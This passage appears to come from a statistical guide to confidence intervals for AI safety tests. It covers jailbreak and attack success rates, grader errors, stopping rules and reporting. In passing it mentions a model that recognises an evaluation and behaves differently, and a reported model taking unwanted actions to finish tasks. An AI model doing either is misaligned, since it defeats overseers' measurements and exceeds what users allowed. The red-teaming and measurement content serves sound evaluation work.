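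The package applies the correction only with at least 15 human labels per condition, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. These minimums are too low for rare harms. With the grader in the earlier example, 15 random labels have a 62% chance of containing no disagreement, and 30 have a 38% chance. The average difference is then zero, so plain PPI leaves the estimate at the flagged rate and adds no uncertainty for the grader's errors. Arawjo suggests adding one imaginary false alarm and one imaginary miss in such cases. This widens the interval, but the estimate stays near 4.7%. The simulations don't show this problem clearly because their standard yes-or-no data had a true rate of 50%.

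### Ten judgments from one grader

Asking the same grader to judge each answer several times may be cheaper than collecting human labels, but it helps mainly with random errors. A grader that mistakes a detailed refusal for a harmful answer will probably do so again.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this with seven open-weight models. Each model judged whether 250 answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 judgments in all. People had already labelled every answer. On the 150 answers from the more balanced of two question sets, the correlation between repeated judgments was 0.50 to 0.93, even among answers with the same true label. By the design-effect formula, ten judgments were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and no number of repeats could be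 worth more than two.

Repeated judgments can also mislead a tester who uses them to estimate the grader's error rates without human labels. A latent class model treats each answer's true label as unknown and estimates the error rates from how often the grader accepted each answer. The usual version assumes that, given the true label, the number of acceptances out of ten is binomial. If the grader repeats its mistakes, most counts are close to 0 or 10, and the binomial model gives low error rates even when many of the judgments are wrong.

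Zhang and Martinez fitted the model in 42 settings (seven graders, three prompts and two question sets). Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that a grader accepts, never contained the value from the human labels. The model also underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42 settings, typically by 31 percentage points.

Replacing the binomial distributions with beta-binomial ones allows for repeated mistakes. The intervals for the false acceptance rate then contained the human-label value in 19 of 21 settings on the balanced set and 12 of 21 on the harder one. They were very wide, averaging 53 percentage points on the balanced set. Most failures were in settings where the grader accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, which the model rules out.

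In simulations with a true rate of 30%, intervals that were calculated by treating one judgment per item as the truth covered the true rate at most 34% of the time. With ten judgments per item, intervals based on the majority vote had 95% coverage when the judgments were independent, 40% when their correlation was 0.5, and 21% when it was 0.9. In a separate simulation with 500 items, a correlation of 0.5 and a reasonably accurate grader, coverage was 14% with majority voting and 95% with prediction-powered inference (PPI) using 50 randomly chosen human labels. PPI still had 95% coverage when the grader was wrong more often than chance, but its intervals were more than twice as wide.

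## Adaptive attacks, stopping rules and many categories

The intervals so far are for tests whose design is fixed in advance. But testers often use the results to decide when to stop, what to try next and which numbers to report. Any of these practices can leave an otherwise good interval with poor coverage.

### Stopping at the first success

Suppose a tester sends the same jailbreak prompt repeatedly and stops at the first harmful answer. There is then always exactly one success, and chance decides the number of tries, *N*. Dividing one by the number of tries overestimates the success rate *p*. If the tries are independent, the estimate averages

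$$E\!\left[\frac1N\right]=\frac{-p\ln p}{1-p},$$

which is about 16% at a true rate of 5%. A success on the first try has a 5% chance and gives an estimate of 100%, which alone adds five points to the average.

The interval that fits this design uses the geometric distribution. If the first success comes on try *n*, the lower limit is the rate at which a success within *n* tries would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is the rate at which *n* − 1 failures in a row would have that probability:

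$$p_L=1-0.975^{1/n},\qquad p_U=1-0.025^{1/(n-1)}.$$

The upper limit is 100% if the first try succeeds. The table compares this interval with those for a fixed number of trials.

| Interval | First success on the eighth try | Coverage at a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −10.4% to 35.4% | 90% |
| Wilson | 2.2% to 47.1% | 85% |
| Uniform prior | 2.8% to 48.2% | 81% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.3% to 52.7% | 99.6% |
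| Geometric | 0.3% to 41.0% | 97.5% |

The Wilson interval misses the true rate mainly when the success comes within the first three tries, so it tends to overstate the rate. The Clopper–Pearson interval has at least its nominal coverage here but is wider than necessary.

A single success gives little information about the success rate, so a tester may continue until *r* tries succeed. *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008) credits this design to Haldane in 1945. The total number of tries, *n*, then has a negative binomial distribution. The exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from the 2.5th percentile of Beta(*r*, *n* − *r* + 1) to the 97.5th percentile of Beta(*r*, *n* − *r*). *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) gives (*r* − 1)/*n* as the estimate of the rate. With five successes and a true rate of 5%, this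 estimate averages 4.9%, while *r*/*n* averages 6.2%.

Intervals rank differently when sampling stops after a set number of events than when the sample size is fixed. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* simulated both designs at a true rate of one in a million. When sampling stopped at five events, coverage was 95.7% for Wald, 92.5% for Wilson and 95.0% for the exact interval. With a fixed sample size and five expected events, coverage was 87.0%, 96.3% and 98.0%, respectively. Wald does better under the stopping rule partly because sampling can't end with zero events.

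Real jailbreak tests usually also cap the number of tries, a design called truncated inverse sampling (Chen, 2008, *A Theory of Truncated Inverse Sampling*). If a try succeeds, the geometric limits still apply. If all *K* tries fail, the interval runs from 0 to 1 − 0.025<sup>1/*K*</sup>, which gives an upper limit of 16.8% for 20 tries.

Stopping after the first success doesn't affect the share of requests with at least one success in *K* tries, because further tries couldn't change a request's result. But it distorts the success rate per response when some prompts succeed more often than others. Suppose half the prompts succeed 50% of the time and half succeed 1% of the time, for an average of 25.5%. With no cap on tries, the first kind needs two tries on average and the second needs 100. Total successes divided by total tries then approaches 1/51, or about 2%. A tester who wants the average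 rate per response should give every prompt the same number of tries, even after a success.

### Stopping when the result looks good

A developer may also keep testing until a model passes. Under the earlier release rule (a Clopper–Pearson upper limit below 5%), a model can pass with no harmful answers in 72 prompts, one in 110 or two in 142. If the developer fixes one of these sizes in advance, a model with a true rate of 5% passes at most 2.5% of the time. If the developer starts with 72 prompts and, whenever the model fails, extends the test, first to 110 and then to 142, the same model passes 4.8% of the time, and with no limit on extensions it would eventually pass.

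Anytime-valid intervals allow the tester to look at the results after every prompt. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, defines them as a sequence of intervals with at most a 5% chance that any interval in the sequence misses the true rate. It builds them from e-processes, which accumulate evidence against each candidate rate. A simple version for *x* harmful answers in *n* independent trials keeps every rate *p* for which

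$$\frac{\int_0^1 q^x(1-q)^{n-x}\,dq}{p^x(1-p)^{n-x}}<20.$$

The numerator is the probability of the data averaged over all possible rates, and the denominator is the probability of the same data if the rate is *p*. If *p* is the true rate, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

This freedom requires more prompts. With no harmful answers, the upper limit falls below 5% after 158 prompts instead of 72. The bound in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) would need about 1,220, because it allows for the variance of a 50% rate, far larger than the variance of a rare harm. A tester who plans only two or three looks can instead divide the 5% error among them.

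*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses Bayesian inference, which it argues is valid under any stopping rule because the posterior depends only on the prior and the data. That is true of the posterior, but coverage at a particular true rate still depends on the stopping rule. The uniform-prior interval for one success in eight tries is the same however the tester decided to stop, but its coverage in the table above is only 81%.

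The order of the prompts also matters, because a test that stops early may cover only the first few topics if the benchmark lists its prompts by topic. *Knowing When to Stop* notes that Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework, can shuffle test items but doesn't by default.

### A hundred linked probes

Under Kaur's rule, a campaign in which each probe depends on earlier replies counts as one trial. Kaur warns that treating the linked probes as independent trials is the most likely way to misuse the statistics in the evaluator's favour.

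If a hundred independent prompts draw no harmful answers, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 2.95%. If the hundred prompts are instead linked probes in one failed attack campaign, the bound on the campaign success rate is 95%. Getting that bound below 5% would take 59 independent campaigns without a success.

Kaur requires each replicate campaign to use a different operator or random seed and to share no state with earlier ones, so it can't build on attacks that nearly worked before. When a few people each run many campaigns, the results are clustered by operator, and the confidence interval has to account for that clustering.

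A campaign with a high success rate is informative only if that rate differs enough between dangerous and acceptable models. Suppose a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous models and 85% of the time against acceptable ones. One failure favours the hypothesis that the model is acceptable by a factor of only 1.5, and five failures favour it by a factor of 7.6. In Kaur's earlier example, where the success rate against acceptable models was 10%, a single failure favours it by a factor of 9. Kaur therefore recommends estimating both rates, using a reference model known to have the dangerous capability to estimate the rate for dangerous models. Even these estimates can mislead if the model under test recognises the evaluation and behaves differently.

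### Reporting the best attack

Suppose a tester tries ten attacks on 50 prompts each, and each attack has a true success rate of 20%. If the results are independent, the highest of the ten measured rates averages 29%, and the Wilson interval for that attack contains 20% only 73% of the time. The extra nine points are due to luck, so a new test of the same attack would average 20%.

The remedy is to choose the attack on one set of prompts and measure its success on a fresh set. The choice can't depend on the fresh results, so an ordinary interval has its usual coverage. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise distinguish in-sample rates, measured on the prompts used to develop an attack, from transfer rates, measured on new ones.

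Zhang, Zhou and colleagues studied this "winner's curse" in capability tests in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026). They tuned instructions for 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions, and reported the best version's score on the same questions they had used to pick it. That score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above their reference value across the four combinations of subject and tuning method.

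Only part of this gap is luck. Their reference is a weighted mixture of all the shortlisted versions, in which a version that scores ten points higher than another gets only about 10% more weight. The winner may therefore beat the reference because it really is better. A fairer comparison is with their single-split method, which picks the winner on some of the questions and scores it on the rest. Using the same questions for both steps gave scores 0.2 to 1.8 points higher than the single-split method. The winner's score on held-out questions is also more relevant for a jailbreak test, since an attacker would use the best attack available, not a weighted mixture.

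Choosing the most harmful-looking of many answers to one request also magnifies grader errors. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers, independently of one another. If an attack collects 25 answers per request and counts any flagged answer as a success, its measured success rate will be about 53% even against a model that never gives a harmful answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* advises validating the grader on the complete procedure, including the selection step.

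### Twenty categories at once

A safety report may give a separate harm rate for each of 20 categories. If the 95% intervals for these rates are independent, the probability that all 20 contain their true rates is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 11 hazards, with 24 seed prompts per hazard and 11 attacks in the analysis. Reporting each hazard for each model would take 88 intervals, of which about four should miss the true rate. Splitting those by attack would take 968 intervals, with about 48 misses.

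Simultaneous coverage is the probability that all the intervals hold together. To make it at least 95% for *m* intervals, the tester raises the confidence level of each one:

$$\text{Bonferroni: }1-\frac{0.05}{m},\qquad \text{Šidák: }0.95^{1/m}.$$

For 20 categories, the Bonferroni and Šidák corrections both set the confidence level of each interval at about 99.7%, so a normal-curve interval extends 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96. Bonferroni is valid for any dependence between categories, while Šidák gives slightly narrower intervals and is exact when the intervals are independent. If 24 independent prompts produce no harmful answers, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 14.2% for one hazard alone and 22.4% with the Bonferroni correction for 11 hazards.

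These high confidence levels magnify the weaknesses of approximate intervals. With 50 trials and a true rate of 0.18%, a Wilson interval at the Bonferroni level for 20 categories contains the true rate only when there are no events, which happens 91% of the time. If all 20 categories had that rate, all their intervals would contain it only 17% of the time. Clopper–Pearson intervals keep the coverage guarantee, so they are the better choice for rare harms.

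Arawjo recommends Šidák intervals for comparisons between models, and notes that familiar corrections such as Bonferroni are too conservative when the models answer the same items. But Šidák intervals are almost as wide as Bonferroni intervals. For the 780 pairwise comparisons among 40 combinations of model and prompt, both extend about four standard errors either side of the estimate. Procedures that use the correlations in the data reduce the conservatism more, such as Romano and Wolf's correction for *p*-values, which Arawjo recommends with at least 30 items.

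Whether to adjust the intervals depends on the claim. A tester needs simultaneous coverage to say that every category's rate lies within its interval, or to single out the worst category after seeing the results. Simultaneous intervals for all ten attacks in the earlier example would also cover the true rate of the attack that scored highest, provided the tester counts every attack tried and tuned none of them on the same prompts. The point estimate for that attack would still be too high.

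For routine monitoring, where a team handles each category separately, ordinary 95% intervals are usually enough. A release rule that requires every category to pass needs no adjustment either. If one category's true rate is at or above the permitted rate, the model can pass only if that category passes, and with Clopper–Pearson limits the chance of that is at most 2.5%. A rule that raises an alarm when any category fails does need an adjustment, because if each of 20 independent categories has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%.

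### Comparing attack success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them, even when the difference is far too large to be chance. They give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence requires that the two target rates be worth comparing, and measurement validity requires that each measured rate be a sound estimate of its target. As an analogy, they describe a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, a flaw that enrolling more patients wouldn't fix.

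*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives an example of the first problem. On the model Vicuna, an attack that rewords requests succeeded on 32 of 50, and one that uses a fictional scenario succeeded on 16. The Wilson intervals, 50% to 76% and 21% to 46%, don't overlap, but the first attack had up to 25 answers per request and the second had one. When both were limited to five answers per request, the rewording attack's success rate was 50 percentage points lower than the other's. That limit also reduced the rewording attack's separate lines of search from five to one, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of answers.

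The same study shows that measurement can fail badly. An attack that translates requests into less common languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases when graded by a search for refusal phrases, but in only 4 of 150 when graded by a language model. It ranked first of eight attacks under the phrase search and last under the language model. Of the 50 Vicuna answers chosen for review, 31 were just translations of the request back into English.

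A grader that is equally accurate on two models can still create a false difference between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the grader correctly classifies about 80% of each model's answers. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, the measured rates average 60% and 46%. The grader corrections covered earlier can fix this if the tester has human labels for each model.

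A confidence interval describes only how far an estimate may be from its own target, so it can't correct a lack of conceptual coherence. When defining the rates, the tester has to settle whether two targets address the same question and whether either is a good measure of safety.

The problem also affects comparisons between categories within one test. Chouldechova and colleagues note that benchmark designers rarely match the difficulty of prompts across types of harm, so a higher rate for one type may only mean that its prompts were easier to get past the model. Maple and colleagues partly avoid this by measuring how much each model's unsafe-response rate changes when attacks are added to the same seed prompts. The average rate rose from 11.1% to 18.7%, with the largest increases for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons. But some requests may be easier to disguise than others, so larger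 increases don't necessarily mean the models protect less well against those harms in general. If the prompts for each harm were a random sample of real user requests, the rates could be compared as rates of harm in actual use.

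## Testing an interval by simulation before relying on it

An interval that did well in a published simulation may do badly on a test with fewer templates or rarer harms. A tester can check this by simulating the planned test beforehand. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2019) is a guide to such studies for medical statisticians, and most of its advice applies to AI evaluations too.

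If trials are independent and the interval depends only on the number of events, the tester can compute coverage by adding up binomial probabilities instead of simulating. *Coverage Probability of Wald Interval for Binomial Parameters* (Chen, 2008) gives an exact method for finding the Wald interval's lowest coverage, and the method also works for other intervals. Simulation is more useful when prompts come in clusters and the tester has to estimate ρ, as in the earlier jailbreak test with 20 templates and ten prompts from each.

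### Building the artificial tests

The tester first writes down the target rate, because it determines what varies between simulated tests. If the result should hold for new templates, each simulated test draws new ones. If the result concerns a fixed list of prompts, each prompt keeps the same probability of the measured outcome, and only the answers vary.

The artificial tests should copy the real one in the number of clusters, their sizes, the number of answers per prompt, and the way the tester picks prompts. Qiu found that the way prompts are picked matters more than it might seem. The textbook design-effect formula predicted that a score would vary 2.77 times as much with ten mathematics templates as with 100, but the measured ratio was 3.52. The 100-template test used a large share of the available templates, which made its scores unusually stable. A formula that allowed for this gave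 3.49.

The simulation should include some true rates low enough that the test could produce no events. For 200 prompts, a reasonable set is 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Values of ρ can come from earlier results, with a wide margin on either side. In Qiu's experiment, predictions of the ratio from pilots with six source questions were mostly between 38% too low and 20% too high. With 15 questions, the range was 11% too low to 16% too high.

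The tester also has to choose how risk varies between templates. In the beta-binomial model, an average rate *p* and an intraclass correlation ρ correspond to

$$\alpha=p\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho},\qquad \beta=(1-p)\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

A harsher model has a few dangerous templates and many that never work. To get the same *p* and ρ, the dangerous templates need a harm rate *h* and a share *w* of the population, where

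$$h=p+\rho(1-p),\qquad w=\frac{p}{h}.$$

At a true rate of 2% and ρ = 0.3, this means 6.4% of templates work 31% of the time. The test then produces no harmful answers 28% of the time, compared with 18% under the beta-binomial model and 2% if all prompts are independent. Nobody knows which model is closer to the truth, so it makes sense to use both, with independent prompts as a baseline.

If an evaluation samples several answers to each prompt, the simulation needs a second layer. After drawing a template's rate, it draws a rate for each prompt from a beta distribution centred on the template's rate, with a separate correlation *r*. Two answers to the same prompt then have a correlation of ρ + (1 − ρ)*r*, which is 0.55 when ρ = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5.

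A tester who has results from many templates on an earlier model can also create artificial tests by drawing whole templates at random from those results. This avoids assuming a distribution, but Morris and colleagues point out that resampling usually covers only one situation.

### What to compute and record

The candidates should include the interval the tester would otherwise have used, such as an ordinary Wilson interval, and at least one that allows for clusters. The Wilson interval is easy to adapt for clusters by replacing the variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* with *Dp*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *D* is the design effect. This gives the Wilson interval on the effective sample size, *n*/*D*. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) recommends Wilson intervals partly because they can be adapted in this way, and finds that the ordinary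 version also does well with Poisson-distributed samples.

The whole procedure fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
set the random seed once
for each data model, true rate p and value of rho:
    repeat R times:
        draw templates, prompts and answers as in the real test
        for each interval method:
            compute lower and upper limits from these answers
            record a hit, a miss below p, or a miss above p
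            record the width, any failure, and whether events = 0
    report coverage, misses on each side, average width,
        results at zero events, and Monte Carlo error
report the average and the lowest coverage of each method
```

A simulation should count misses on each side separately, because an interval entirely below the true harm rate is usually the more dangerous mistake. The interval width shows how much precision is lost for better coverage. Results with zero observed events show whether a method gives a usable upper limit, a useless interval from 0% to 0%, or an error message.

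Morris and colleagues also suggest checking what they call bias-eliminated coverage, which is how often the interval contains the average estimate instead of the true rate. If this is close to 95% while ordinary coverage is poor, the intervals are wide enough but centred on the wrong value. The intervals from the earlier grader with false alarms fit this pattern, since they usually contained the flagged rate but not the true harm rate.

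Small coding errors can change the results completely, so the tester should first run a case with a known answer, such as the earlier example of 50 independent prompts at a true rate of 2%. Resetting the random seed in each run can also make the artificial tests share random numbers, and some bootstrap software resets it without warning.

### How many runs are enough

Simulated coverage is itself an estimate. If *R* artificial tests give a coverage of *c*, its standard error, known as the Monte Carlo error, is

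$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{R}}.$$

At 95% coverage, 2,000 runs give a Monte Carlo error of about 0.5 percentage points. The medical study *A comparison of the statistical performance of different meta-analysis models* used 2,000 runs for this reason. However, 93 of the 100 simulation studies that Morris and colleagues reviewed didn't mention Monte Carlo error.

A simulation can estimate average coverage precisely and still have a large error at each true rate. Bowyer and colleagues reported a very precise average, but they used 200 data sets for each combination of true rate and sample size, so the error for a single combination was about 1.5 points at 95% coverage.

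All the methods should be tested on the same simulated evaluations, so that chance affects them in similar ways. Suppose that in 2% of simulations one method's interval contains the true rate and another's misses it, and that the reverse never happens. With 2,000 shared simulations, the estimated difference in coverage has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. With 2,000 separate simulations for each method, the standard error would be about 0.7 percentage points.

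Reports should give the lowest coverage as well as the average, because a real evaluation has only one true rate, and coverage at that rate may be poor even when the average is good. Morris and colleagues advise against averaging over true values at all, since a method should work at each of them.

The lowest coverage estimate tends to be too low because the tester picks it after seeing the results. If 100 combinations of settings all had exactly 95% coverage, the lowest estimate would average about 93.8% with 2,000 runs per combination. The tester should rerun the worst few combinations with new random numbers and perhaps 10,000 runs each, which lowers the Monte Carlo error to about 0.2 percentage points.

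### Binomial, Poisson and design-effect intervals compared

For large tests, the earlier formula for ignored clusters gives the binomial interval's coverage without simulation. A Poisson interval is wider by a factor of √(1/(1 − *p*)), so its coverage is

$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{D(1-p)}}\right)-1.$$

An interval that multiplies the binomial standard error by √*D*, with *D* known, has 95% coverage throughout.

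| True rate | Design effect | Binomial | Poisson | Known design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| 5% | 2 | 83% | 84% | 95% |
| 5% | 4 | 67% | 69% | 95% |
| 50% | 1 | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| 50% | 2 | 83% | 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 4 | 67% | 83% | 95% |

At a rate of 50% and a design effect of 2, the Poisson interval still has 95% coverage, but only because two errors cancel. The Poisson model leaves out the factor 1 − *p*, which doubles its variance estimate at this rate. It also leaves out clustering, which doubles the true variance. The errors cancel whenever the design effect equals 1/(1 − *p*), which is 1.05 at a rate of 5% and 10 at a rate of 90%. A tester who simulated only a rate of 50% with a design effect of 2 could wrongly conclude that Poisson intervals allow for clusters.

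### Where small tests depart from the table

The formulas assume that the measured rate follows a normal curve and that the tester knows the design effect. The example with 20 templates shows what happens when the first assumption fails. Suppose the true rate is 5%, ρ is 0.3, and all the harm comes from the 15% of templates that work a third of the time. The number of these dangerous templates in the test is binomial, and for any given number of them, so is the number of harmful answers. A tester can therefore calculate coverage exactly, treating the design effect of 3.7 as known.

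| Interval | Large-sample formula | Exact coverage | Entirely below the true rate | Entirely above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, ignoring clusters | 69% | 72.9% | 13.1% | 14.0% |
| Garwood (Poisson), ignoring clusters | 70% | 75.8% | 13.1% | 11.2% |
| Wald with known design effect | 95% | 86.5% | 13.1% | 0.5% |
| Wilson with known design effect | 95% | 96.0% | 0% | 4.0% |

Even when the design effect is known, the Wald interval misses the true harm rate too often. Harmful answers come in bursts, so their count has a long upper tail, and tests with three or fewer give intervals that are too low and too narrow. The Wilson interval avoids those misses, and its remaining misses all overstate the harm rate. A tester can also check simulation code by confirming that it reproduces this table to within Monte Carlo error.

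Estimating ρ adds another problem, because in 18% of these tests at most one of the 20 templates is dangerous, which leaves very little evidence about how templates differ. If only one answer is harmful, the analysis-of-variance estimate of ρ is exactly zero. The Wilson interval then has an upper limit of 2.8%, which is below the true rate, whereas using the known design effect would give 7.5%. If no answers are harmful, ρ can't be estimated. The simulation should therefore estimate ρ from each run's data, as the tester will have to do with the real results.

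### How a simulation can mislead

A simulation favours any method that assumes the model used to generate the artificial data, as happened in the earlier experiments with matched priors. For example, the beta-binomial upper bound was 3.4% for 20 templates with no harmful answers and a ρ of 0.3. At a true rate of 3.5%, the bound is too low in about 5% of tests, as intended, if risk follows a beta distribution. It is too low in about 11% if a few dangerous templates cause all the harm, which a simulation using only the beta distribution would not show.

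Leaving out failed fits can distort estimated coverage even more. With the same dangerous templates, a true rate of 2% and a known design effect, the Wald interval has 72% coverage, because 28% of tests find nothing and give an interval of zero width. If the analyst drops those tests as failures, coverage appears to be 99.8%. Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies*, reviewed 482 simulation articles and found that only 23% mentioned such missing results. They describe how the handling of these results helped create a popular medical rule that a regression needs ten events per variable. Later research traced the original findings to the way the simulation had treated fits that didn't converge.

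The remedy is to report how often each method fails in each setting, and to simulate the whole procedure, including what the tester would do after a failure. For instance, the tester might fit a beta-binomial model and, if there are no events, count each template as a single trial. The simulation can then score the procedure on every simulated test.

A simulation limited to true rates between 10% and 90% would miss most of the rates where common intervals have their lowest coverage. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, calculated the lowest coverage for 250 independent trials at true rates between 1% and 99%. It was about 88% for Jeffreys, 93% for Wilson and 94% for Agresti–Coull. Even with 2,000 trials, the lowest coverage for Jeffreys and Wilson was no higher than 94%.

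A subtler mistake is to check the intervals against the wrong true rate. In the 20-template design with ρ = 0.3, an ordinary binomial interval contains the average rate over all possible templates about 69% of the time by the large-sample formula, but it contains the average rate of the 20 templates in that particular test about 98% of the time. A programmer who computes the "true rate" from the drawn templates would therefore approve an interval that too often misses the average rate over all possible templates.

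The way clusters are drawn can also bias the estimate. In Qiu's tests on programming tasks, every eligible repository had the same chance of selection, although some contain far more tasks than others. This made the average score 3 to 4 percentage points lower than the full-benchmark score, an error that a simulation with interchangeable clusters wouldn't show.

Finally, a tester can adjust the settings until a favourite method looks best. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, showed this with a prediction method they had invented and expected to have no advantage. In their preregistered simulation, it performed almost identically to the standard method it was based on. They then changed the simulated data, removed that standard method from the comparison and reported only selected results, which made the invented method look superior. A tester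 can guard against this by fixing the rates, values of ρ, data models and candidate intervals before the first full run, and by publishing the code with the results for every setting.

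## Which interval to report and what to report with it

The Wilson interval is a good default for independent prompts. The table lists a main choice and a fallback for each common situation, and shows when a tester shouldn't claim an interval for the target rate.

| Situation | Main interval | Fallback | Claim no interval if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent trials | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson, if the harm is rare | the tester kept or dropped prompts according to this model's answers |
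| A decision needs guaranteed coverage | Clopper–Pearson, one-sided if only the upper limit matters | Anytime-valid interval, if the tester checks results during the test | the tester changed the rule or the sample size after seeing results |
| About 20 or more clusters | Wilson on the effective sample size, with Dean and Pagano's adjustment | Beta-binomial likelihood | no record shows which trials belong together |
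| Few clusters, but earlier results | Wilson on an effective sample size that uses the earlier ρ | The same with ρ = 1, which counts each cluster as one trial | there are only one or two clusters and the earlier tests were too different |
| No events | Exact one-sided upper bound, chosen in advance | The same bound, counting each cluster as one trial | the grader may never recognise this kind of harm |
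| Counts over time | Garwood | Quasi-Poisson on the log scale, if events come in bursts | nobody recorded the hours or conversations |
| A grader that makes mistakes | PPI++ with a random sample of human labels | Rogan–Gladen, with error rates measured on this model's answers | people checked no random sample of the answers |

Many tests fall into several rows. If prompts share templates and the grader makes mistakes, the cluster bootstrap with a grader correction, described earlier, accounts for both. If a release decision needs a guarantee but the prompts come from templates, the tester can draw templates at random and run one prompt from each, which makes the trials independent.

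When the last column applies, the tester can still publish the counts, a separate rate for each attack family, or an interval for the flagged rate that is labelled as such.

### What to publish beside the interval

Readers can check an interval, or replace it with a better one, only if they know what went into it.

| Publish | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| The event count, as a whole number | Whether 6% means 3 in 50 or 60 in 1,000 |
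| The number of trials and their unit (response, prompt or campaign) | Which rate the interval describes |
| Answers per prompt | Whether 75 trials are 75 prompts or 15 prompts tried five times |
| The number of clusters, their sizes and how the tester chose them | Whether the result extends to new templates or topics |
| ρ or the design effect, and its source | How far the tester widened the interval |
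| The method | Whether its coverage is good at rates this low |
| The level, and whether it is one-sided or two-sided | Whether the upper limit allows a 5% or a 2.5% chance of error |
| The grader's error rates and the number of human labels behind them | Whether the interval describes harmful answers or flagged ones |

Kaur's template for red-team tests that find no harm has 22 fields, which testers fill in once for each harm category and model. It includes most of the items above but has no field for the grader's errors. It also has fields for the smallest difference the test was designed to detect, set in advance, and for the attack procedure's success rate on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says laboratories already hold all the data the template requires. They probably do have the counts, but some would have to run extra tests to get the success rate.

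The template also has a field for the claim that the result supports. Suppose a model gives no harmful responses to AdvBench's 520 prompts, treated as independent. A tester worried about a 1% harm rate can claim that this result shifts the odds at least tenfold towards a rate of 0.5%, but a tester worried about a 0.01% rate can claim only the upper bound of 0.57%.

For the earlier test with 20 jailbreak templates, a good report could fit in one sentence:

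> The evaluation used 20 randomly drawn templates, with ten prompts per template and one response per prompt. Two people labelled all 200 responses, disagreeing on four before discussion, and judged 12 harmful (6.0%). The two-sided 95% interval is 2.0% to 16.6% (Wilson with Dean and Pagano's adjustment; ρ = 0.30, design effect 3.7).

A poor one would be:

> The model resisted 94% of jailbreaks (± 3%).

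The poor sentence uses the Wald margin for 200 independent prompts. A reader would conclude that the harm rate is unlikely to be above 9%, when the adjusted upper limit is nearly 17%. The sentence also gives no counts, so the reader can't correct it.

### How papers and system cards report rates

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 19 models refuse requests for help with biological research. It sent each of 141 prompts to each model five times. It reported Wilson intervals because many of its rates are close to 0% or 100%. These intervals count every answer as an independent trial.

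The effect is clearest in a separate set of 15 prompts that any well-aligned model was expected to refuse at least 95% of the time. Seven models each refused all 75 times, and the reported interval is 95.1% to 100%, with a lower bound just above that standard. But if a model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, the test has only 15 independent trials, and the interval is 79.6% to 100%.

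The effective number of trials is probably closer to 15 than to 75. When Weidener and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 4.7 on the main benchmark, they found 23 prompts that only the newer model usually refused. Those prompts accounted for 112 changed answers, almost five each, so the five answers to a prompt nearly always changed together.

The regressions in the paper do allow for clustering, and they estimate that the odds of refusal are 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The interval is 14.6 to 30.3 with clustering by prompt, and 5.7 to 77.6 with clustering by model. Weidener and colleagues consider the wider interval correct because the comparison is between groups of models, and adding prompts doesn't add models. Even that interval may be too narrow, because only four of the 18 models in the regression are Anthropic's.

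The paper also defines a refusal in two ways. The definition in the methods section includes non-responsive answers but not indirect refusals, while the one in the results includes indirect refusals but not non-responsive answers. The overall rate is nearly the same either way (30.4% or 30.2%), but the difference could matter for a model that often deflects. Weidener and colleagues publish the number of refusals and trials for every model on the 15-prompt set, so readers can recalculate those intervals.

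Developers rarely publish enough detail for readers to interpret a harm rate. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate. None of the nine disclosures gave the information about dependence needed to interpret the rate.

Recent system cards still contain claims that are hard to check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says in its summary that the model's election integrity results were slightly below Opus 5's but "within the margin of error". That could mean the margin for one model's score or for the difference between the two scores, which are different numbers.

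Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 took certain unwanted actions to complete users' tasks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This would be true of 1 case in 20,000 completions or 900 in ten million. If the completions were independent, the exact upper confidence limit would be 0.028% for the smaller sample and just under 0.01% for the larger.

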